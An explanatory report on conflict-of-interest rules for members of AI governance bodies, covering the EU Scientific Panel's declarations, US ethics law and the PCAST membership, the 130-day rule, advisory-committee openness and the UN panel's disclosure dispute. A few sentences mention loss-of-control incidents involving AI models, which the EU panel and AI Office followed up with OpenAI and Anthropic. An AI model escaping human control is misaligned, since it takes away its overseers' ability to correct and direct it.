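# Conflict-of-interest rules for members of AI governance boards: financial disclosure, gifts, lobbying logs and recusal

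## AI governance boards and what counts as a conflict of interest

An AI governance board is any standing body whose members advise on, assess or oversee artificial intelligence for a government, an international organisation or a company. People who know enough to sit on one often have worked for an AI company, own shares in one or run a laboratory that one funds. Conflict-of-interest rules address these ties by requiring members to declare their finances, report or refuse gifts, and sometimes stay out of a decision or sell assets.

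Most AI boards are too new to have much of a record, so much of the evidence on how conflict-of-interest rules work comes from committees that advise on drugs and vaccines, and from general ethics and lobbying law. The usual definition of a conflict of interest also developed in medicine.

### Four kinds of body

A statutory expert panel is one required by law, such as the EU's Scientific Panel under the AI Act of 2024. The European Commission says the panel has 60 members, most of them academics. They advise the AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising general-purpose AI models, and can alert it to a model that poses a risk across the EU. In October 2026 they held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of AI models.

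Presidents and ministers also choose their own advisers. In the United States, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) can have up to 24 members. The first 13 appointees, listed in the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026), include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which builds AI models, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips they run on. Taylor noted in *White House Announces PCAST Members* (2026) that almost all of them are current or former chief executives of large technology companies. In October 2026, the White House's AI task force agreed to commission a report on AI risk from PCAST. Gold reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) that the report's subjects include "model control and accountability".

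International panels answer to many governments at once. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity under the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). They write a yearly assessment of research on AI's opportunities and risks. They cannot set rules, and according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, nobody at the UN reviews or approves their findings.

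Some governance bodies are inside AI companies. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect directors of the company. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the board of directors oversees the company. Unlike most outside advisers, these trustees and directors can change what a company does.

### Primary and secondary interests

In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993) defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence judgement about a primary interest. The primary interest is whatever a professional role exists to serve. For a doctor, this is the patient's welfare; for a member of an AI board, it is sound judgement about AI on behalf of the people the board serves. A secondary interest is anything else the member stands to gain,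 most obviously money, but also promotion, recognition or a favour for a friend.

Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, later made the test more precise by requiring reasonable grounds, based on past experience with similar cases, for believing that the risk is substantial. Most secondary interests, such as earning a living, are legitimate within limits. They become a problem only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision. Thompson does not think money corrupts people more than ambition or friendship does, but rules focus on it because it is easier to measure and compare.

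A conflict of interest is a situation, so pointing one out is not an accusation. It exists whether or not the person gives in to it. People often reply that they would never let money sway them, which may well be true, but they still have the conflict. Thompson gives two reasons for not investigating motives. Outsiders can hardly ever establish why someone reached a decision (the person may not fully know either), and a serious attempt to find out would require an intrusive inquiry into many people's lives.

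Judging decisions on their merits, rather than looking at the finances of the people who make them, is often not enough. Many of the people affected by a decision cannot assess it, and those who can may only be able to do so after the damage is done. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter by a committee on medicine that built on Thompson's work, adds that many decisions are close calls with plausible reasons on several sides, so whether people accept the result can depend on whether they trust whoever made it. This applies well to AI panels, because few people outside a company and its evaluators can check a judgement that a certain model poses a systemic risk.

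Conflicts also come in degrees, which Thompson judges by the likelihood of undue influence and the seriousness of the harm that could follow. Undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is large relative to normal earnings in the profession, when the relationship is longer and closer, and when the member has more freedom to decide. Seriousness depends on what is at stake, how many people the decision affects and whether anyone independent reviews it. A formal alert from the EU panel needs votes from at least a simple majority of its members, which limits the damage that one member who owns shares can do at that stage. The same member has much more influence as rapporteur, the person who leads the work on an opinion.

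### Appearances and other people's money

Many codes tell members to avoid even the appearance of a conflict, meaning circumstances in which a reasonable outsider would doubt a member's impartiality even if the member has broken no rule on financial interests. Thompson thinks policies should drop the phrase. People assessing a conflict of interest cannot see motives, so all conflicts are already matters of appearance. Contrasting "apparent" conflicts with "actual" ones suggests that apparent conflicts are milder, and that a real conflict begins only when the member has favoured the wrong interest, by which point the problem is a different offence, perhaps bribery. A loose notion of appearance also lets people treat badly informed suspicion as a charge.

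This argument is good against sloppy drafting but weaker against the idea itself, because an informed and reasonable person can see a problem just outside the financial rules, such as a holding slightly under the threshold or a close friend who is not a relative. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires panel members to declare any interest that "may reasonably be perceived to compromise" their independence. A June 2025 draft from the United Nations (2025) covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts, but the final resolution covers "all conflicts of interest" without those adjectives. On Thompson's view, this change lost nothing, provided that whoever reads the declarations understands "conflict" as he does.

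An imputed interest belongs to someone else, such as a spouse, child, employer or business partner, but the rules treat it as the member's own. Without imputation, a member could remove a conflict by moving shares into a spouse's name. The choice of which relationships count is partly arbitrary. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) defines close family as a spouse or registered partner, children and stepchildren, and parents. That definition omits siblings, but the Commission's general definition of a conflict looks wide enough to cover a member whose brother founded an AI company.

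### What a conflict of interest is not

Bias is a lean in someone's judgement, and a conflict of interest is a circumstance that makes bias more likely. Either can exist without the other, since a shareholder may judge fairly and someone with no stake may be prejudiced. Divided time is a separate problem, which the National Academies call a "conflict of commitment". Yoshua Bengio, for example, is a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel and also sits on the EU one. The usual worry in such cases is whether the person gives each post enough attention.

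Intellectual commitment is harder to separate from expertise. An expert who has argued for fifteen years that AI could escape human control, or that such fears distract from present harms, will bring that view to the board's work. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) observed that the panel's stress on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrored the research agendas of some of its best-known members. They said they did not doubt those members' integrity, but they wanted the panel to explain how it had chosen and ranked its topics, since readers otherwise could not tell a considered judgement from a by-product of the panel's membership. (Dignum disclosed having served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.) Such an explanation seems the right remedy for conviction, because members' views are part of the expertise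 the panel recruited, and excluding everyone with a settled opinion would rule out most of the field.

Regulatory capture happens to institutions. A regulator is captured when the industry it oversees steers it, so that its decisions regularly serve the industry over the public. Members' shareholdings can contribute, but a body can also be captured without them, for example because it depends on companies for its information. Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the UN panel's claims about AI capabilities rested heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them, even though the panel had warned about developers assessing their own systems. They also found no declarations of individual members' interests in the report, but added that this was "not evidence of capture".

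The US government's AI testing centre is the current example of political pressure from above. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a small division of the Commerce Department that assesses the safety of new AI models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, cites two anonymous former officials as saying that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a similar account from the news site The Information, in which three senior CAISSI officials would answer to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. If the account is right, Kratsios supervises people who test the technology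 industry's models while co-chairing PCAST, a council full of technology executives.

Critics told the Associated Press they feared that someone might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring a division with $10 million a year more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre had stopped publishing its safety reports, and Congress was asking why by August, but neither story shows that anyone changed a result. Even a tester with no shares or friends in the industry has a superior who may dislike a finding, so the problem is not a conflict of interest on the tester's part. Every employee wants to keep their job, and treating that wish as a secondary interest that requires recusal would leave nobody to run the tests. The protection has to come from the reporting line. Members of the EU panel have this protection under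 Article 68 of the AI Act, in the text at ai-act-law.eu, which states that they "neither seek nor take instructions from anyone".

State pressure can also create a personal conflict. When the General Assembly appointed the UN panel, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. An expert whose career depends on a government has a secondary interest in pleasing it, even if it does not pay them, but a nomination alone does not establish that dependence.

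### Three test cases

A professor whose laboratory runs on a grant from an AI company has a moderate conflict of interest. The grant may not affect the professor's own salary, which makes the conflict milder than one created by a consulting fee. The National Academies rank payments to an institution, under its oversight, as less serious than payments that raise a researcher's income. But the professor still has a secondary interest in getting the grant renewed, because it pays for students and equipment. That interest grows with the share of the laboratory's budget that comes from the company and the number of years the company has funded it.

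Under the EU rules, a panel member may not be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one. If the university signed the grant agreement, the professor arguably has no contract with the company and stays eligible. But the declaration form covers any support in the past five years to the candidate "or the research entity to which you belong", including non-financial support, which would presumably include free computing time.

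A former employee who still holds shares in the company is a clearer case. Their salary has stopped, but the value of their shares still depends on how the company does, and shares in a fast-growing AI firm may be worth many years of a normal income. Even someone who resigned in protest and publicly criticises the company benefits financially if a regulator treats it leniently. A harsh decision about a competitor can also raise the value of the shares, so the interest extends to matters that never mention the company. The EU's independence test does not obviously exclude this person, because it concerns employment and contracts during the term of office. Candidates disclose such shares in the declaration, which covers current investments above a set size.

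Most conflict-of-interest rules would not find a conflict in a campaigner who has strong published views about AI but no money at stake. On the whole they are right, although Thompson includes recognition in his list of secondary interests, and a casebook from the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) describes non-financial conflicts as permeating academic research. A campaigner known for one position would lose face by abandoning it, as would any professor with a theory. If reputation alone disqualified people, the rule would exclude nearly everyone worth appointing, and officials would have no way to measure whose reputational stake was too large.

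Conflict-of-interest rules can also do harm by being too broad. The Ash Center, a Harvard institute that studies democracy, recounts Thompson and Archon Fung's example of an economist barred from work on federal student loan policy because she had student debt, like tens of millions of other Americans. Fung and Thompson argue that such rules discredit sensible ones and deter capable people from public service. A better response to the campaigner is to appoint people who disagree with them. The case is different if the campaigner holds a post, even an unpaid one, in an organisation that works on AI. EU candidates must declare such posts, including those at non-profits, and an organisation that raises money by promoting a particular warning has a financial interest in whether a panel endorses it.

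### The tools

Five tools recur in the rules for these bodies. All of them address the interests and contacts of individuals, so they do little when the institution itself is captured or exposed to political pressure.

Disclosure requires a member to file a declaration of interests, a written list of holdings, income, posts and ties that may be public or confidential. Thompson's standard is that it should contain what the affected people would want to know to judge how severe a conflict is. The other remedies also depend on disclosure, because nobody can order a member to sell shares that nobody knows about. Gift rules limit favours, on the theory that even a cheap dinner or paid trip creates a sense of obligation. A contact log is a public record of who met or wrote to an official, when and about what, and it can reveal influence that involves no money.

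Recusal and divestment go further than making a conflict public. A member who is recused withdraws from the matter but keeps the seat and the shares. Divestment removes the interest itself, because the member sells the holding or gives it up. Thompson's general rule is that more severe conflicts should face more rigorous procedures, and he allows that a body may sometimes need a conflicted expert badly enough to keep that person involved under independent supervision. A waiver is official permission to take part in a matter despite a conflict.

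## Which members the rules cover

In the United States, the rules for someone who advises the government on AI depend mostly on their legal status, and much less on their wealth or influence. Suppose four people who each own $1 million of Nvidia shares meet to discuss a rule on chip exports. A regular federal employee would probably commit a crime by taking part. A special government employee, whom an agency expects to serve at most 130 days in a year, would face the same law but could get permission more easily. A representative member, who is there to speak for the chip industry, could argue for Nvidia, and so could a friend of the president who had no appointment.

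### Four legal labels

The criminal statute, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, forbids federal employees to participate personally and substantially in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. A particular matter focuses on specific parties or on a discrete class, such as one industry. The statute treats the financial interests of an employee's spouse, minor child, business partner or outside employer as the employee's own.

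| Status | Section 208 | Financial disclosure | Gift rules | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular employee | Applies in full | Senior officials file public reports; many others file confidential ones | Apply | None |
| Special government employee | Applies, with an extra ground for waivers and some exceptions | Usually a confidential report | Apply, with room for ordinary perks of an outside job | At most 130 expected days in a year |
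| Representative member | Does not apply | No federal ethics report | Do not apply | None |
| Informal adviser | Does not apply | None | Do not apply | None |

NIH's *Overview of the Ethics Rules for Special Government Employees*, a guide for health committees that explains rules for the whole executive branch, describes an exception that lets a committee member who is a special government employee work on a matter affecting an entire industry even if their employer belongs to it. The conflict must come solely from the member's job, and the matter must affect the employer only as part of that industry. The exception does not cover conflicts from owning shares, and it does not apply to independent contractors. A salaried researcher at an AI laboratory could therefore advise on a safety rule for all AI laboratories, while a colleague with a large shareholding would need a waiver. AI companies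 often pay their staff partly in shares, so the exception probably helps fewer people in this industry than in university medicine, for example.

Representative members are not covered by these rules because they are not legally government employees. The exemption is somewhat reasonable, since a ban on industry bias would defeat the purpose of giving industry a seat. It becomes a problem when a committee treats a representative's advice as independent.

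Informal advisers can become government employees without an appointment letter. In 1977 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that an informal presidential adviser did not become a government employee by giving the president an opinion, but did by calling and chairing meetings of officials and coordinating the administration's work on a subject.

### Counting to 130 days

Before the appointment, the agency estimates in good faith how many days the person will serve over the next 365, and the 130-day limit applies to that estimate. Cusick (2007), in *Counting Days of Service for Special Government Employees*, told agencies that the estimate settles the person's status for the whole year, even if they work more than 130 days. Cusick was then director of the Office of Government Ethics, which interprets these rules for the executive branch. The agency has to make a new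 estimate for the following year, and another low estimate is harder to defend after a large overrun.

A day with any paid work counts as a full day, however brief the work, and weekends and holidays count like other days. Some unpaid work does not count, such as filling in forms, scheduling meetings, sending a brief email about the committee's business, or reading an article at home for fifteen minutes. However, a day full of such emails does count.

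Suppose an unpaid adviser attends six all-day meetings, spends twenty days drafting a report and sends one short email on each of a hundred other days. That adviser has served 26 days, because the email days don't count. If the government had paid for the time spent on each email, the total would be 126, just under the 130-day limit. Unpaid members of a council that meets a few times a year are therefore very unlikely to come near the limit.

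Some other rules use a 60-day limit, counting days actually served in the past year. A special government employee who has served more than 60 days may not represent anyone else before their own agency on a matter involving specific parties. For those who have served 60 days or fewer, the restriction covers only matters they worked on for the government.

Congress created the category, with its looser rules, in 1962 because the older law treated occasional advisers like full-time officials. Cusick cites a lawyer's complaint from the time that qualified people repeatedly had to turn down part-time posts. But 130 days is about half a working year, which is enough time to run a policy as well as advise on one. The system also relies on agencies to estimate advisers' days honestly and on advisers to track their own days.

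### What the Federal Advisory Committee Act adds

The ethics rules apply to people, while the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies to committees and is meant to make them open and balanced. The U.S. Code (2010) defines an advisory committee as any board, panel, task force or similar group that the president or an agency establishes or uses to obtain advice or recommendations.

The Department of Energy's *Advisory Committee Charter* (2019), written for the first Trump administration's PCAST, shows the rules that apply to such a committee. A federal officer had to approve every meeting, prepare the agenda and attend. Anyone could file comments, and anyone could attend meetings unless the energy secretary found a legal ground for closing them. The committee's records were open to the public under freedom-of-information law.

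The Act also requires a fair balance of viewpoints, but courts have disagreed on whether judges can enforce this requirement. The Act does not itself forbid members from having a financial stake in their advice.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence became subject to open-records and open-meetings rules, but these did not cover its members' finances. Congress created the commission in 2018 as an advisory body. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and its members included Safra Catz of Oracle, who now sits on PCAST. The commission at first met in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued for its records, and the government argued that freedom-of-information law did not cover the commission. A federal judge in Washington, Trevor McFadden, rejected that argument in December 2019. The government then argued that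 a body could not be both an agency under that law and an advisory committee under the 1972 Act. In June 2020 McFadden ruled that the commission was both, so it had to open its meetings.

CNBC reported in October 2022, a year after the commission closed, that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chair. It found no indication that he had broken any ethics rule, and a spokesperson said he had followed all of them. The commission had urged the government to spend much more on AI. Readers of its reports could study the minutes of its open meetings but had no list of the chair's investments to compare with its recommendations.

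The Act has large gaps even for committees. It excludes committees created by the National Academy of Sciences and groups made up wholly of federal employees, however closely they work with industry. Government regulations also exclude meetings where officials collect individual opinions without seeking a group's advice. The Act does not cover a company's own safety board because the board does not advise the government.

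### The president's council as a test case

PCAST is an example of how these categories apply to people with very large stakes in AI. The physicist John Martinis is the only university scientist among the 13 appointees announced on 25 March 2026. Besides Huang and Zuckerberg, five have led or founded large technology companies: Sergey Brin of Google, Catz and Larry Ellison of Oracle, Michael Dell of Dell and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD. Marc Andreessen runs a venture capital firm, Fred Ehrsam co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and David Friedberg invests in agriculture and software. Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard run nuclear energy companies, which hope to sell power to data centres and other customers.

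With Kratsios and his co-chair, David Sacks, the council has 15 of a possible 24 members. Sacks left his post as White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in March but was still co-chair in May. Taylor noted a promise of further appointments "in the near future". In late October *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026), the council's official White House page, still said the president had appointed its "first members".

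*President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), the executive order in the Federal Register that created the council, does not specify the members' ethics status. Its description of them as "distinguished individuals and representatives from sectors outside of the Federal Government" could fit either special government employees or representative members. The 2019 charter made everyone except the chair a special government employee. The present members do the same kind of work on the same unpaid terms, so they most likely have that status too.

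Their declarations would be confidential in that case, and if they were representatives they would not have to file any. The public can still learn about some of their holdings, because executives of listed companies report their shares in those companies to the securities regulator. Private portfolios are harder to see. The Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026) counts at least 125 AI investments held by Andreessen's firm, and a confidential form would not show outsiders Andreessen's share of the gain from each.

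If the members are special government employees, section 208 could limit their work on the AI risk report that the White House task force has requested. A recommendation to license advanced AI models would focus on the AI industry, so Zuckerberg would need to recuse himself or get a waiver because he owns shares in Meta. The statute would not apply to a recommendation to improve science teaching, because it would affect so many groups. Gold reported that the task force had 120 days to do its work and planned to engage with the developers of the most advanced models. Some of those developers' leaders and investors could therefore probably influence the same advice both as members and through their companies' contact with the task force.

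The administration openly wants industry on the council. The order's stated purpose includes "unleashing private-sector creativity" and securing American technological dominance. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025) describes a plan to include leading scientists and technologists from industry, academia and government. When the members were announced, Kratsios said the council would look at what new technologies mean for American workers, while Sacks stressed winning in AI. It is reasonable to argue that people who build chips, data centres and reactors know what limits their construction, and that a president who wants more of them built should ask these people for advice. Huang's interest in selling chips is also well known, so people are unlikely to mistake his advice on chips for a neutral opinion.

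Critics object to the members' interests and their expertise. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence on government, called the council a way for its members to lobby without hiring lobbyists. R&D World's *All 13 of Trump's first science advisors have a financial stake* (2026) put the combined wealth of five members at $874 billion at the end of March. FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, doubted in *Trump Appoints Tech Moguls to PCAST* (2026) that people with so little experience of research or policy could do the job. The complaint that the council has "just one scientist" is overstated, because Su, DeWitte and Mumgaard also hold doctorates, as FABBS pointed out.

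The comparison with earlier councils is stronger evidence. In Trump's first term, according to Taylor, eight of the 15 members were university scientists. The other seven came from companies, but only two were chief executives; the rest were chief technology officers or heads of research. A head of research also has a stake in the company, but it is usually smaller than a chief executive's, and a head of research is closer to the technical questions. The administration could have drawn on industry's knowledge with less conflict of interest.

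The council has also been slow to publish records, and open-meeting rules reveal little about a committee that does not meet. In February 2026, Rep. Foushee's office (2026) complained in a letter to the co-chairs that there were no recent public records of the council's progress or membership, more than a year after the president had re-established it.

### Separate rooms in Europe, and a British appointment

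The EU has tried to keep independent advice and industry advice apart. The Scientific Panel is closed to employees of AI providers. Companies can sit on the Advisory Forum, a separate body of 174 members that advises the Commission and the member states' AI Board. Article 67 of the AI Act requires the forum to balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, among companies, small firms and others. Civil society groups, academics, standards bodies and two EU agencies also have seats.

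Readers of a forum opinion can therefore see that industry helped write it, and nobody has to pretend that a company's delegate is impartial. The division also limits companies' power. Only the Scientific Panel can issue a formal alert about a model, so a company on the forum cannot trigger one against a competitor or vote one down.

This seems better than seating people with and without a stake on the same council under the same title. But it does not equalise influence, because a large company can assign full-time staff to the forum's work, while a panel member is usually an academic with another job. Membership is also an imperfect guide to who has a stake, because a panel member's laboratory may depend on company grants, and an academic on the forum may have no commercial ties.

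In Britain, ministers can appoint an adviser directly and agree terms with them, so those terms matter more than a statutory label. In June 2023 the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair its new taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The taskforce later became the AI Security Institute, which tests such models. Hogarth had written in the *Financial Times* that spring that he had backed more than 50 AI start-ups. The government said he had agreed to measures to manage conflicts of interest, including giving up personal holdings in companies that build foundation models or safety tools for them.

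Those holdings are the most directly exposed to the taskforce's findings. The promise did not cover companies that build products on other firms' models, although the taskforce's view of those models could affect these companies' value too. Still, the British public learned which kind of investment the government considered incompatible with the post. The ordinary US rules for committee members do not guarantee that much unless a member receives a waiver, which agencies must generally make available to the public.

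### Ways out of coverage

The simplest way to avoid the ethics rules is to call a member a representative. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that at least three agencies had long appointed most or all of their committee members this way. GAO's *Federal Advisory Committees* attributed this partly to limitations in the guidance from the Office of Government Ethics. The label spares the agency a conflict review and the member a disclosure form, so both have a reason to prefer it even when the committee needs the member's independent judgement.

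The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the label more narrowly. Its two committees on opioids each have 11 core voting members and may add one industry representative, who cannot vote and is exempt from the conflict rules. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) reports that in April 2025 the FDA commissioner, citing low public trust, announced that the agency would remove industry representatives wherever the law allowed. The law requires them on some committees. Removing the representative from a committee like the two on opioids doesn't change who votes, but the committee loses a member whom everyone could recognise as speaking for industry.

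In the same year the FDA held five meetings of what it calls "expert panels". FDA officials told GAO that these panels are different from advisory committees and that the Federal Advisory Committee Act does not apply to them. Yet the agency's website describes them as independent groups of scientists who review evidence and offer recommendations for regulatory action, which sounds very much like the Act's definition of an advisory committee. The regulations give a basis for distinguishing individual from collective advice, and the agency might argue that its panelists each speak only for themselves. That argument is weak when the agency chooses the topic, selects the experts and seats them together in public. An AI agency could easily do the same by inviting a dozen researchers to a "roundtable" on model risks and asking each of them what the agency should do.

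Moving the work to a subgroup can also avoid the openness rules. In 1982 President Reagan set up a commission of business executives, usually called the Grace Commission, to find savings in government. Its 36 task forces, staffed largely by people from private companies, studied the agencies and drafted the reports. A campaign group sued to open the task forces' meetings. The courts ruled in 1983 that the task forces were not advisory committees, because they reported to the commission's executive committee and did not advise the president directly. The Act includes subgroups, but the government's regulations now generally exempt those that report only to a parent committee.

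PCAST's founding order allows the same arrangement. The co-chairs may create subcommittees and technical groups that "provide preliminary information directly to the PCAST", and the 2019 charter had almost identical wording. Such groups are useful because fifteen busy people cannot write a technical report themselves. But if a subgroup drafts the report on AI risk in private and the full council approves it in an open meeting, the public will see very little of how the recommendations were developed. A subgroup member who is a special government employee would still have to obey section 208, but an outside volunteer with no appointment might not.

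People can also advise officials informally. Catz held no official post in Trump's first administration but was a close outside adviser, according to the Revolving Door Project. She was accused of arguing against Amazon, Oracle's competitor for a $10 billion defence contract, at a private dinner with the president. Amazon lost the contract, though not necessarily because of the dinner, and the Pentagon eventually cancelled the project. As an outsider, Catz had no duty to stay out of a decision that affected Oracle.

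Joining a council does not end this kind of access to officials. Huang said on Joe Rogan's podcast that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had told him to call whenever he needed access to the president or the administration. Huang said they were available every time he called. If he is now a special government employee, he may not lobby officials for Nvidia on a specific-party matter, such as an export licence, that he also works on for the council. He can still call about a licence the council has never discussed, at least until he has served more than 60 days. After that, a wider ban applies, but it covers only specific-party matters before the agency he serves, so he could still call about export policy in general.

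## Financial disclosure and what it leaves out

Members covered by the ethics rules usually start by filling in a declaration of interests. Most declarations cover jobs, unpaid posts, investments and the interests of close family, and some also cover income and debts. They differ in how large an interest must be before a member lists it, whether the member gives an amount, how far back the declaration goes and who reads it. Those details determine whether an outsider can tell a professor who owns a few Nvidia shares from one whose retirement depends on them.

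### The two US forms

Senior US officials file the Office of Government Ethics' Form 278e. Anyone can request a copy, and the office posts the filings of the most senior appointees online. The filer lists outside positions, income, agreements with past or future employers, assets, debts above $10,000 and, in yearly reports, trades and gifts. The filer includes an asset if it was worth more than $1,000 at the end of the reporting period or brought in more than $200. The assets of a spouse or dependent child count too.

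Filers report most values as ranges. The lowest band for an asset is $1,001 to $15,000, but higher bands are much wider, with one covering $1 million to $5 million and the next $5 million to $25 million. ProPublica's page *Kevin Hassett* presents the filing of the man President Trump picked in January 2025 to direct the National Economic Council. Hassett listed ten outside positions, including a seat on an advisory council at Coinbase Asset Management and consulting work for Citigroup. His reported assets total between $6.1 million and more than $25 million.

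Officials file a financial disclosure within 30 days of starting, every May while they hold the post, and once more after leaving. They must also report share trades above $1,000 within 45 days, so the public can learn of a serving official's sale fairly quickly.

Form 450, the confidential version, requires much of the same information as the public form, but not the value of any item. An ethics official at the agency reads it and may ask questions, but the public cannot obtain it. A special government employee files the public form only if the agency expects more than 60 days' work in the year and the post carries senior-level pay. Most committee members therefore file Form 450, on appointment and at each reappointment.

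This arrangement is defensible, partly because someone who gives the government six days a year will be more willing to list their investments for one official than for the public. Section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest statute, also depends mainly on whether a member has a stake, and much less on its exact size, so a list of names is often enough for the official to spot a problem. But the public has to trust that the official read the form carefully, and that isn't a safe assumption. Federal inspectors once found omissions on nearly all the approved forms of advisers to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

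### The EU panel's published declarations

Article 68 of the EU's AI Act (text at ai-act-law.eu) requires every expert on the Scientific Panel to draw up a public declaration of interests and obliges the AI Office to "actively manage and prevent" conflicts. The details are in the European Commission's implementing regulation of March 2025.

Under Article 10(3) of that regulation, candidates submit the declaration with their application and include relevant facts about close family. Article 10(4) requires them to update it before they join the panel or its reserve list, and again whenever their circumstances change. If an expert breaks these rules, Article 10(5) allows the AI Office to take "all appropriate measures", up to dismissal. Article 12 requires the panel's secretariat to publish the declarations "without undue delay", with each expert's CV and signed commitments to confidentiality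 and the public interest.

An earlier draft said that experts "shall not have financial or other interests in a provider" of AI, according to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel*. The final Article 10(2) rules out only employment and contracts with a provider, so shareholders can join if they declare their shares. A ban on all "other interests" would have been hard to apply, since it might have excluded a professor with free computing credits. But the final text also dropped the ban on direct shareholdings, which would have been easy to apply.

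The disclosure form in the European Commission's call for candidates has eight headings. Candidates declare jobs, consultancy, legal work, seats on decision-making boards, research support and expert testimony from the past five years. They declare only current investments, and only those worth more than €10,000 in a single company or carrying at least 5% of its votes. The remaining questions cover intellectual property, close family and anything else that could seem to undermine the candidate's independence.

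Unlike the US public form, the EU form has no question about debts and no column for amounts. It has only a box for a description, so an expert could answer with either "shares, about €40,000" or just "shares".

The five-year disclosure period is useful on this panel. Miles Brundage, one of the 60 experts, left OpenAI in October 2024 and so had to list that job. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel has since contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. A past job at a company could make an expert too lenient or too harsh towards it, but it is also one of the best ways to learn what to ask. The regulation requires the Commission to consider possible conflicts when it assigns tasks, which it could not do sensibly without a record of where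 people used to work.

Incomplete forms could also cause legal trouble. In guidance for its breast cancer experts, the European Commission (2025) warned that someone might use a false or incomplete declaration in the EU courts to challenge a decision based on the expert's advice. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* predicted that AI providers would win such challenges if the panel was not objectively impartial, and cited a recent drug case in which that had happened.

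The breast cancer guidance also sensibly has experts list their interests and a separate evaluation panel decide whether any of them amounts to a conflict. The AI panel mostly follows this model. Commission departments assess each form, and the privacy notice for candidates mentions checks against public information such as publications. But the question about family covers only interests that "could be seen as undermining" the expert's independence, so experts have to judge their own spouses' interests before the Commission sees anything. Simply asking for the spouse's employer would have avoided this.

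The European Commission publishes the experts' biographies and declarations as one PDF on the panel's web page. It also takes technical measures to keep the declarations out of search results, presumably because they can name the experts' spouses, children and parents. As a result, someone who searches for an expert's name will not find their shareholdings.

Each expert's declaration stays online only while the expert serves. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced two-year appointments on 1 June 2026, so the declarations of anyone who isn't reappointed should come down around June 2028. That may be before anyone knows whether the panel's early advice was good, so researchers who want to study the panel later will need saved copies.

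### The dispute over the UN panel

Members of the UN's scientific panel on AI have to disclose their interests too, but the UN doesn't have to publish what they disclose. The June 2025 draft of the General Assembly's resolution only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts. The final version requires them to do so in their nomination papers and, once appointed, "on an ongoing basis". It doesn't specify who reads the disclosures, how often members renew them, or what happens to a member who leaves something out.

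The United Nations' FAQ presents the disclosure requirement as a safeguard of the panel's impartiality. The public gets a page of short biographies (United Nations, *Panel Members*). These reveal some conflicts. Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, counted four members whose main job is at a large US technology company (Oweke, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*). The EU panel would bar them if they worked for an AI provider. The biographies do not show what the other 36 members own.

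Tucker and colleagues objected to the missing declarations of members' interests and also to how the UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026 disclosed its donors. The report named the donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but did not give amounts or conditions, or separate money from help in kind. (Tech Policy Press, which published their article, added that it has itself received money from the Omidyar Network.) The General Assembly's resolution encourages contributions that are "made public in the interest of full transparency". A list of names arguably meets that wording, but readers cannot tell from it whether a donor paid for a few plane tickets or most of the secretariat.

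Tucker and colleagues wanted the UN to publish full declarations and set up a standing conflict-of-interest committee with rules on recusal. They also wanted donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government's money could be traced to a particular piece of work. They thought both changes were up to the member states and the UN Secretariat. Oweke reads the resolution as giving the panel more freedom to set its own rules. Because governments could not agree on detailed procedures, the co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write their own, which could include rules on conflicts. If Oweke is right, the panel does not have to wait for the General Assembly. Individual members could also publish their own declarations, since nothing in the resolution forbids it.

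The dispute grew in September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which the panel had assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". A tie to a donor who once backed an AI company is weaker than owning part of the company, and might amount to a grant to a member's institute several years ago. But outsiders can't judge how weak the tie is without the details that a published declaration would contain, so the secrecy makes it harder for members to answer the charge.

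Yoshua Bengio belongs to both panels, so readers of the UN's reports can already look up his interests in the EU's PDF.

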